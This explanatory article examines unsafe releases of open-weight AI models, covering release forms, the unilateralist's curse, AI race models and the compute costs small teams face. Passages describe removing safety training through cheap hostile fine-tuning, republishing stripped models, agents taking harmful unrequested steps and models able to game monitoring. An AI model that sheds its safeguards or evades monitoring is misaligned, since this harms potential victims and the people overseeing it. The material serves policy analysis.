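# Unsafe AI releases by rogue or under-resourced teams, and whether governments can police them

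## What is an unsafe release, and which teams are in question?

An unsafe release makes an AI model available when its capabilities or behaviour create a serious risk that its safeguards do not contain. Those safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, the filters around it and the monitoring of its users. Open-weight models cause the most concern because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall the copies. One team that publishes a dangerous model can therefore undo the restraint of all the others. Researchers and officials disagree about how likely and how harmful such releases are, and about whether governments could prevent them or contain the damage.

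### Weights, training and inference

The models behind services such as ChatGPT are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make the next output slightly better. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model. People often call a downloadable model "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they have little need to because they already have the weights.

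Training a model and running it, which engineers call inference, differ hugely in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the first and heaviest stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. For inference, simple arithmetic gives the order of magnitude. A model of 100 billion weights, at one byte each, fills about 100 gigabytes; a common data-centre chip carries 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold it. A model ten times larger needs thirteen. That is still beyond most households, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing and expertise. (They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at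 Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.)

Lawmakers and researchers measure training by its total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, C comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N operations, so the finished model could write some 30 trillion tokens before its use had consumed as much arithmetic as its training. Some laws apply only above a set amount of training compute, a compute threshold, on the reasoning that more computing usually makes a more capable model.

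A team doesn't have to pay for the expensive stage itself. In fine-tuning, it takes an existing model and trains it a little further on a small set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal drafting or to stop it refusing requests. In distillation, it trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time), because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it spreads frontier capabilities to other models even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

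### Forms of release, and what the developer can do after each

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, programmatic and downloadable access in between. When a model is dangerous, these options are most usefully compared by which powers the developer keeps.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | Withdraw it? | Patch it? | Monitor use? |
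|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service (a website or app) | Answers only | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| API (a connection for other software) | Answers, sometimes fine-tuning | Yes, even user by user | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Limited download | The weights, for approved users | Not reliably | Only if users install the new version | Barely |
| Public download | The weights, for anyone | No | Only if users install the new version | No |

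Developers can no longer fully control a model once the file leaves their machines. Solaiman warns that a developer who limits downloads to approved users cannot fully check whether those users pass the weights on. Delaying the release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. Hosting sites can delete a published model, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies already on private disks.

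Developers can also move along the scale in steps, which lets them stop before the last one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, report that Z.AI gave vetted security partners its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights last. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, announced on 3 December 2026 that approval to offer a model online would no longer imply approval to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

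Some critics think the distinction between open and closed models is misleading. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The same attack worked on Meta's downloadable Llama-2. So a closed model is no safer than an open one if its owner lets customers retrain it unchecked. But once the attack was discovered, OpenAI could screen the examples or shut down the service, whereas Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama-2 already in circulation.

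### Three ways a release can be unsafe

The most familiar danger is that people will use the model to do harm. General-purpose models can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. On a hosted service, the developer can refuse a request or ban a customer, but it can do neither when someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer.

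A model may also behave dangerously when its user means no harm. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, may take harmful steps that nobody asked for. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights makes this worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release aggravates it. This only compares open models with closed ones, and does not show that an open model will behave well. Tse and colleagues also observe that a flaw in a widely used open model, including an ability to game monitoring, spreads into every product built on it, and that a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Bad behaviour discovered after release is therefore harder to fix in an open model than in a closed one.

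The last danger is that someone can easily alter a harmless-looking model to do either of these things. Most users lack the skill, but Tse and colleagues describe how one competent group can strip the safeguards and republish the model for them to download. The alteration can also be unintentional, since fine-tuning on innocent, commonly used data can weaken refusal training without the user noticing.

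Evaluators should therefore judge the model an attacker could make from the published file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning for this reason. Exame reports that under a new policy, DeepSeek will test candidates for download with the filters of its online service switched off. This is only a partial test, because an attacker would also retrain the model.

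Whether it is unsafe to release a capable model with weak safeguards depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another may add almost nothing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a long run of releases, each adding little to the one before, can add up to a large increase in risk. Safety also depends on the society that receives the model. Tse and colleagues would set the limit partly by resilience, such as the state of cyber defences or whether firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and tolerable a few years later.

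### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People feared technologies that would put mass destruction within anyone's reach before open-weight AI existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this fear in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

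His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce. In the imagined history, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Secrecy would eventually have failed because other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and a few of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have done so.

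Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law in secret, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

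Easy nuclear weapons illustrate only one type of vulnerability. Others arise when powerful actors gain by striking first, when many people each do a little damage, or when a technology has a hidden flaw that nobody detects in time. When the threat comes from individuals or small groups, a more destructive weapon can endanger civilisation even if it is harder to make. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but probably not if the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions.

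Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, applied the concern to AI. He argues that governments can monitor the most powerful models as long as building them requires huge, visible data centres. Smaller models, hidden projects, training across scattered machines and published weights would all make monitoring harder. AI also differs from nuclear weapons because a model needs expensive training only once and can then be copied almost for free, while every bomb needs its own fissile material.

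The analogy has limits. A file of weights cannot explode, and an attacker still needs materials and skill, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it hard to say how far material barriers still hold people back in biology and chemistry. Defenders can also download the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and researchers need open weights for some kinds of safety work. The remedies have drawbacks too. Bostrom's general protection against easy mass destruction includes real-time surveillance of everyone. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that government restriction is currently the greater risk because of its effects on innovation and liberty. That judgement is about current models, and it could be right even if some later model proved too dangerous to publish. Bostrom's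 argument includes no evidence that any existing model is a black ball.

### Which teams

Bostrom's scenario depends on the rare person who wants destruction. Most teams that might publish an unsafe model are more ordinary, and a measure that would stop one team may have no effect on another.

A rogue team knows the rules or shared norms on release and ignores them. It may be a group that removes the safeguards from someone else's model and uploads the result, or a thief who publishes stolen weights. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025.) Guidance and free safety testing would not stop such a team, so a government would have to find and punish it, or keep it from getting the chips or the base model.

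An under-resourced team may not intend to break any rules. It can build or adapt a capable model, but it lacks the people or money to test and protect it. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models by fine-tuning, editing and merging them, to give auditors full access, and to compare the results with what other tools already offer. A team of five that spent a few weeks fine-tuning a downloaded model will seldom manage all of this. Fines would not give the team the means to do it, and the team may be unable to pay them. Shared test facilities, ready-made safeguards and short, readable rules might help. Kembery expects more teams of this size as the computing power needed for a given capability falls, though he acknowledges that the trend could stall.

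A well-funded team in a hurry has the staff and laboratories to test its model, but cuts the testing short because a competitor is about to launch. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company cut its tests short or just kept them private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models at the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't promise that Meta would publish one, and Meta may have done the tests privately. A large company has assets to lose and a known address, so a duty to disclose, an outside audit or the threat of a lawsuit can change its behaviour in ways they would not change a rogue team's.

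These descriptions can overlap, and a team may move from one to another. "Rogue" is also hard to apply where there is no agreed norm to break. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another thought too dangerous. Z.AI and DeepSeek have since helped write conditions for release, but those conditions are voluntary and bind nobody else. A competent, law-abiding team can still look at the same evidence as its rivals and sincerely conclude that publication will do more good than harm. When each team can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

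## Why might one team release what the others hold back?

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every team means well. Suppose several teams have each trained a model that might help criminals write malware, and each has to judge whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most teams will probably see that, but the team that most overestimates the benefits may still publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

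In their model, N teams consider a release whose true value to the world is V*. Each team's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the team releases if its estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, let p be the probability that any one team mistakenly judges it positive. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one team releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each team has a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance of a release is about 23 per cent with five teams, 64 per cent with 20 and 99 per cent with 100. The risk rises because there are more teams, even though each is just as careful. With 20 teams, the chance of a release would fall to 5 per cent only if each team made the mistake no more than about once in 390 cases.

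The size of p depends on how bad the release is compared with the errors teams usually make. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each team then has a 16 per cent chance of judging a release worth −1 to be beneficial, and with four teams its release is about as likely as not. For a release worth −3, the chance with four teams is below 1 per cent. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is moderate or hard to assess. Even so, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), includes a proof that P approaches certainty as the number of teams grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong a team can be.

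The teams in this model have no selfish motives and are not too optimistic on average. Commercial interests or a general bias towards optimism would make a harmful release even more likely.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. It may be too early to judge whether they were wrong. The harm is clearer in the case of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same before him, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

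### When teams share evidence or mistakes

Real teams' errors are correlated, because the teams read the same research and often run the same safety tests. If 20 teams all relied on a single test and always accepted its result, they would in effect make one judgement, and a 5 per cent error rate would mean a 5 per cent risk that at least one of them errs. If they relied on four separate evaluators, with five teams following each, that risk would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Correlation thus makes it less likely that any team errs. But when a shared test misses a danger, every team that relies on it will miss the danger too.

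Teams are less likely to make a harmful release if they pool different evidence. If five teams are considering a release worth −1 and each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases is 58 per cent. If they first average their estimates, the random errors partly cancel and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. This only works if each team knows something that the others don't, since averaging five copies of the same test result adds no information. Sharing can also be difficult because teams may not know who else has a similar model, and to explain why a model is dangerous they may have to reveal how to misuse it. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after they have seen the same facts.

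A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a team's decision only makes a difference if no other team releases. So before acting on a favourable impression, a team should ask what it would believe if all the others had considered releasing and declined. In the post's example, 15 teams each have an impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all acted on their impressions, a harmful release would have a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. Fully rational teams with a favourable impression would release only about 15 per cent of the time, which would reduce that chance to 43 per cent. They would also miss a beneficial release about 18 per cent of the time.

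Bostrom and colleagues know this solution but doubt that people can do such calculations in practice. The post cites a study in which firms bidding in federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. That finding may not apply to model releases. A firm that overbids loses its own money, but a dangerous model mostly harms people other than its developer, so the developer has less reason to learn from the mistake.

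### The GPT-2 replication of 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. On 20 August, it published a version half the full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students from Brown University with no previous experience of language models, announced that they had trained a full-size replica and put it online.

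Gokaslan and Cohen started from the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed it to match GPT-2's design. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they built a substitute from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free. They argued that many others could do the same, so withholding OpenAI's model gave little protection, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

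Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had already faced the same choice. In June 2019 he said he would publish his own replica of GPT-2, but he changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI staff and other researchers. Another team released a similar model within three months anyway.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows how one small team can override the caution of another, but it is a poor example of the harm that the curse predicts. Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right about this model, but that would be little evidence that publishing current models is safe. Current models can do far more damage than GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs but could not operate software by itself.

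### Racing to be first

Companies and states, unlike Gokaslan and Cohen, are often trying to beat rivals to a valuable product, which gives them a reason to take risks even when they judge the danger correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

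A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider a team that knows nobody's skill, including its own. If it reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Each such gain is worth s × e, the difference between winning safely and letting an equally safe rival win. The price is a higher risk of disaster, but the team only pays it if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and price balance when

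s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. When more teams join, each becomes less likely to win and so less likely to face the consequences of its own shortcuts. The advantage it gets from a shortcut stays the same, so every team chooses less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

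| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than shortcuts, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. For example, when the importance of skill relative to shortcuts (μ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

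Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams can see when a shortcut could decide the race. A leader that sees its closest rival just behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this result depends on an unrealistic assumption, that the highest score always wins. In the paper's own model, two states compete and luck also affects who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter measures how strongly a small lead affects the chance of victory. It is still at least as safe for the states to know nothing about ability as for each to know only its own. But unless decisiveness is high, making both states' abilities public is safer than each knowing only its own, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

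Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an illustration. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Reliable information might have prevented this. But a few historical cases chosen to fit a model cannot confirm it, and nobody can directly measure how decisive the present AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw the practical lesson that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can itself make competitors less careful.

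They also consider what happens when the loser tests its technology too. This is closer to the situation with AI models, since a company that comes second usually still launches its product. Risk rises in this case because both states spend less on safety. Each state's own precautions protect it less when its rival may also cause the disaster.

### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

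Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different answer from Armstrong and colleagues. In his model, two competitors are more dangerous than one, but further competitors reduce the danger. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and the player more likely to win a prize. But if any player goes past an unknown danger point, all of them suffer the same catastrophe.

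A player's chance of winning is its strength raised to a power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. When α is high, even a slight advantage in strength greatly raises a player's chance of winning. Polborn works through an example in which the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. With α = 30, his formula gives a probability of catastrophe of 42 per cent for two competitors, 32 per cent for five and 12 per cent for 20.

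The two models differ in when a shortcut endangers the team that takes it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner builds an AI, so a team with many rivals will probably never face the risks it was willing to take. In Polborn's model, everyone deploys something, and a player that loosens its restrictions more than the others do endangers itself whether or not it wins the prize. Adding players doesn't reduce that danger, but it does reduce the benefit of loosening restrictions, because a slightly stronger product is unlikely to decide the outcome against many rivals.

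Polborn's result applies only to the safest of several possible equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing its choice alone). Complete recklessness by all players is always an equilibrium too, because a player that is careful while everyone else is reckless falls behind without making the world any safer. If α is high enough, it is the only equilibrium. Polborn also assumes that even the keenest player values the prize no more than it fears the catastrophe.

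The comparison also holds the keenest player's preferences fixed while the number of players changes. In his model, that player alone determines how careful everyone is. A new entrant that wants the prize more than any existing player could therefore make the race more dangerous, even though another competitor like the existing ones would make it safer.

Open-weight releases resemble Polborn's model in that many teams can publish and the least safe release may do the most damage. But if criminals use an open-weight model for fraud or to attack a hospital's computers, its developer may suffer very little. The fear of catastrophe that restrains Polborn's players would then be weak, and adding more teams might not produce the caution he predicts. His assumption that developers share the harm is more reasonable for a disaster that would kill them along with everyone else.

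### When holding back is the mistake

The unilateralist's curse is a problem only when the act is harmful, and it is most serious when the act can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a milder form applies to reversible acts, because people waste effort undoing them or fail to notice the harm in time. If a release is beneficial, each team's freedom to act alone is an advantage, since one team's excessive caution doesn't stop the others.

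History gives some support to people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They doubt that conforming to the majority would have improved history overall, because dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. They cite, among others, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. But they reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped to offset this. Modern science rewards those who publish first, so it may no longer need that correction.

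Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that ordinary institutions already contain the problem in many fields. A chemist can safely send a promising but doubtful drug molecule on for testing because later trials should catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three. He is less worried about small companies, because regulators can more easily withdraw their products afterwards. That argument doesn't apply to published weights, because regulators cannot recall the copies, however small the team.

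Giving every team a veto would prevent most harmful releases, but one overly pessimistic team could block a useful release, much as one permanent member can block a UN Security Council resolution. To compare possible rules, suppose there are five teams with the same independent errors as before, and that a harmful release is worth −1 and a beneficial one +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful release happens | Chance that the beneficial release happens |
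|---|---|---|
| Any team may release | 58% | over 99% |
| Any team may release, but only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen team decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The teams average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any team may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting and averaging do well on both counts, but the figures assume that the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams shared the same mistaken belief, a vote would confirm it.

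### Remedies, and who would ignore them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group as a whole has no bias either way. Teams could follow it by sharing their evidence before they decide, or by lowering their own estimates to allow for the curse. They could also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, through a vote, an existing law or a body with authority over the matter.

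In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on safety guidelines. Some scientific journals later agreed to screen papers that could help people make biological weapons. Both arrangements began voluntarily and relied on people who cared about their standing among colleagues.

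Deciding who should take part in such a decision about AI is harder. If only teams with a capable model can vote, the vote excludes those who thought the technology too dangerous to build. Outsiders who would be harmed have a strong claim to a say, but they may lack the technical information needed to judge the danger, and sharing that information could spread dangerous knowledge. A participant may also vote while intending to go ahead with a release whatever the result.

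Deliberation would help an under-resourced team most, since other developers could share test results that it couldn't afford to produce. It could also sway a careful team that had misjudged the risk, as happened with Leahy. A rogue team would ignore the discussion, the vote and the advice to be more modest about its own judgement. A common authority could stop such a team only by denying it the model or the computers, or by threatening punishment credibly enough to deter it. National authorities would leave part of the problem unsolved because, as Bostrom and colleagues observe, when each country decides for itself, the country that judges an activity most favourably is the one most likely to allow it.

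## How much computing and money does a small team need?

How much computing and money a small team needs depends mainly on whether it trains a model from scratch, adapts one that someone else has published, or runs a published model as it is. Training a capable model from scratch takes millions of dollars, even counting only the final run. Teams have adapted existing models using about $20 to about $500,000 of computing, and some capable models run on a gaming computer.

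### Training from scratch

The best-known figure for this route is $5.576 million, which DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, published in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 chips, and the main stage of training took less than two months. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. With N at 37 billion and D at 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

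The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and gets 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because the implied price is about $1.16 per hour.

But $5.576 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes staff and data collection, because it is hours multiplied by a rental price. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

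Experiments probably account for much of the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that developers use most of their computing for experiments. Even Z.AI and MiniMax, Chinese developers with far fewer chips than their American rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Salaries matter too. Epoch AI puts a junior DeepSeek researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 20 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, not far below the price of V3's final run.

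The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, described some of these extra costs in *Olmo 3* (2025), its paper on the models of that name. In one late stage of training, the team tried four values of a single setting at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took almost 37,000 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 an hour. Another such search should have taken 18 hours but lasted several days because the machines were unstable. A team without spare chips or experienced engineers would have to guess the settings and might waste its only run.

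*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the costs of other open models. A later Olmo model with 32 billion weights took about 1.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $2.75 million. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours spread across 4,096 chips, which would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could afford this, but a group of hobbyists could not unless someone donated the computing or training across scattered machines became practical. The resulting model would still be well short of the frontier, where development costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

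### Adapting or distilling an existing model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, V3 had scored 39 per cent. R1 scored 80 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

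*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Of this, $202,000 went on a preliminary model called R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating training examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. Press reports of an 80-hour training run refer to this last stage, which used 512 chips. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek gives no price, and the base model, V3, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

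R1 therefore cost DeepSeek far more than $294,000. Another team might spend closer to that amount, because DeepSeek published V3's weights and anybody can start from them. That team would also have DeepSeek's description of the method, though it would still need some trial runs.

Smaller projects cost much less. Examples in *Buy versus Build an LLM* include SEA-LION, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to South-East Asian languages, and the reinforcement-learning stage of a MiniMax model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model whose developers said it cost about $4,500. The paper also gives a rental price of $2.49 an hour for an H100 GPU in April 2026. At that price, each experiment in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) would cost between $20 and $45. These experiments trained small models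 to write summaries that help another model solve puzzles.

| Project | Starting point | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | None | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | MiniMax's own base model | 258,000 | $530,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| SEA-LION 70B | Llama | 76,000 | About $190,000 at $2.49 an hour |
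| DeepScaleR | A small model distilled from R1 | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| Summary-writing models | Open models of up to 4 billion weights | 8 to 18 | $20 to $45 |

The cheapest projects improve one narrow skill in a small model. A team that wants broad ability at low cost can distil a stronger model instead. DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning six smaller open models on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates total 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on three passes through the examples would take 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the training formula. That is about 1,900 chip-hours, or about $4,000, at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3. The 32-billion model scored 73 per cent on the AIME, not far behind R1, and 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which R1 scored 72. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 29 and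 34 per cent on the two tests.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several reasons. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to well-known tests. Most developers will also need to do their own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

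The developer of a closed model can try to block large-scale copying of the model's outputs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. If the stronger model is open, nobody can stop a team from collecting its outputs.

### Running a published model

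A team that is content with an existing model doesn't need to train anything. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. These models fit on the card because users can store each weight less precisely, which makes the model slightly less accurate. At half a byte per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

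The Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, one of the models in the comparison, in July 2025. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond. In December 2024 o1, then one of the strongest closed models, had scored 75 per cent, and by July 2025 the best closed model had reached 87 per cent. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Its data end in August 2025, and the result may not hold for newer frontier models.

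The largest open models need more hardware, but a team can rent it. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so they need nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.49 per chip per hour, that costs about $22 an hour or $540 a day, plus some extra for the memory that holds the text the model is processing. A small team could afford this for weeks. It could not serve millions of users this way, but attacking a single target does not require that.

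### How fast does the cost fall?

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give two examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. These examples imply that costs fell by factors of about 3.8 and 3.2 a year, respectively.

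Better chips account for the smaller part of the fall in training costs. The amount of machine-learning computation that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, or grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite studies of algorithms alone. One found that the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Another extended the data to 2022 and found that the computing needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

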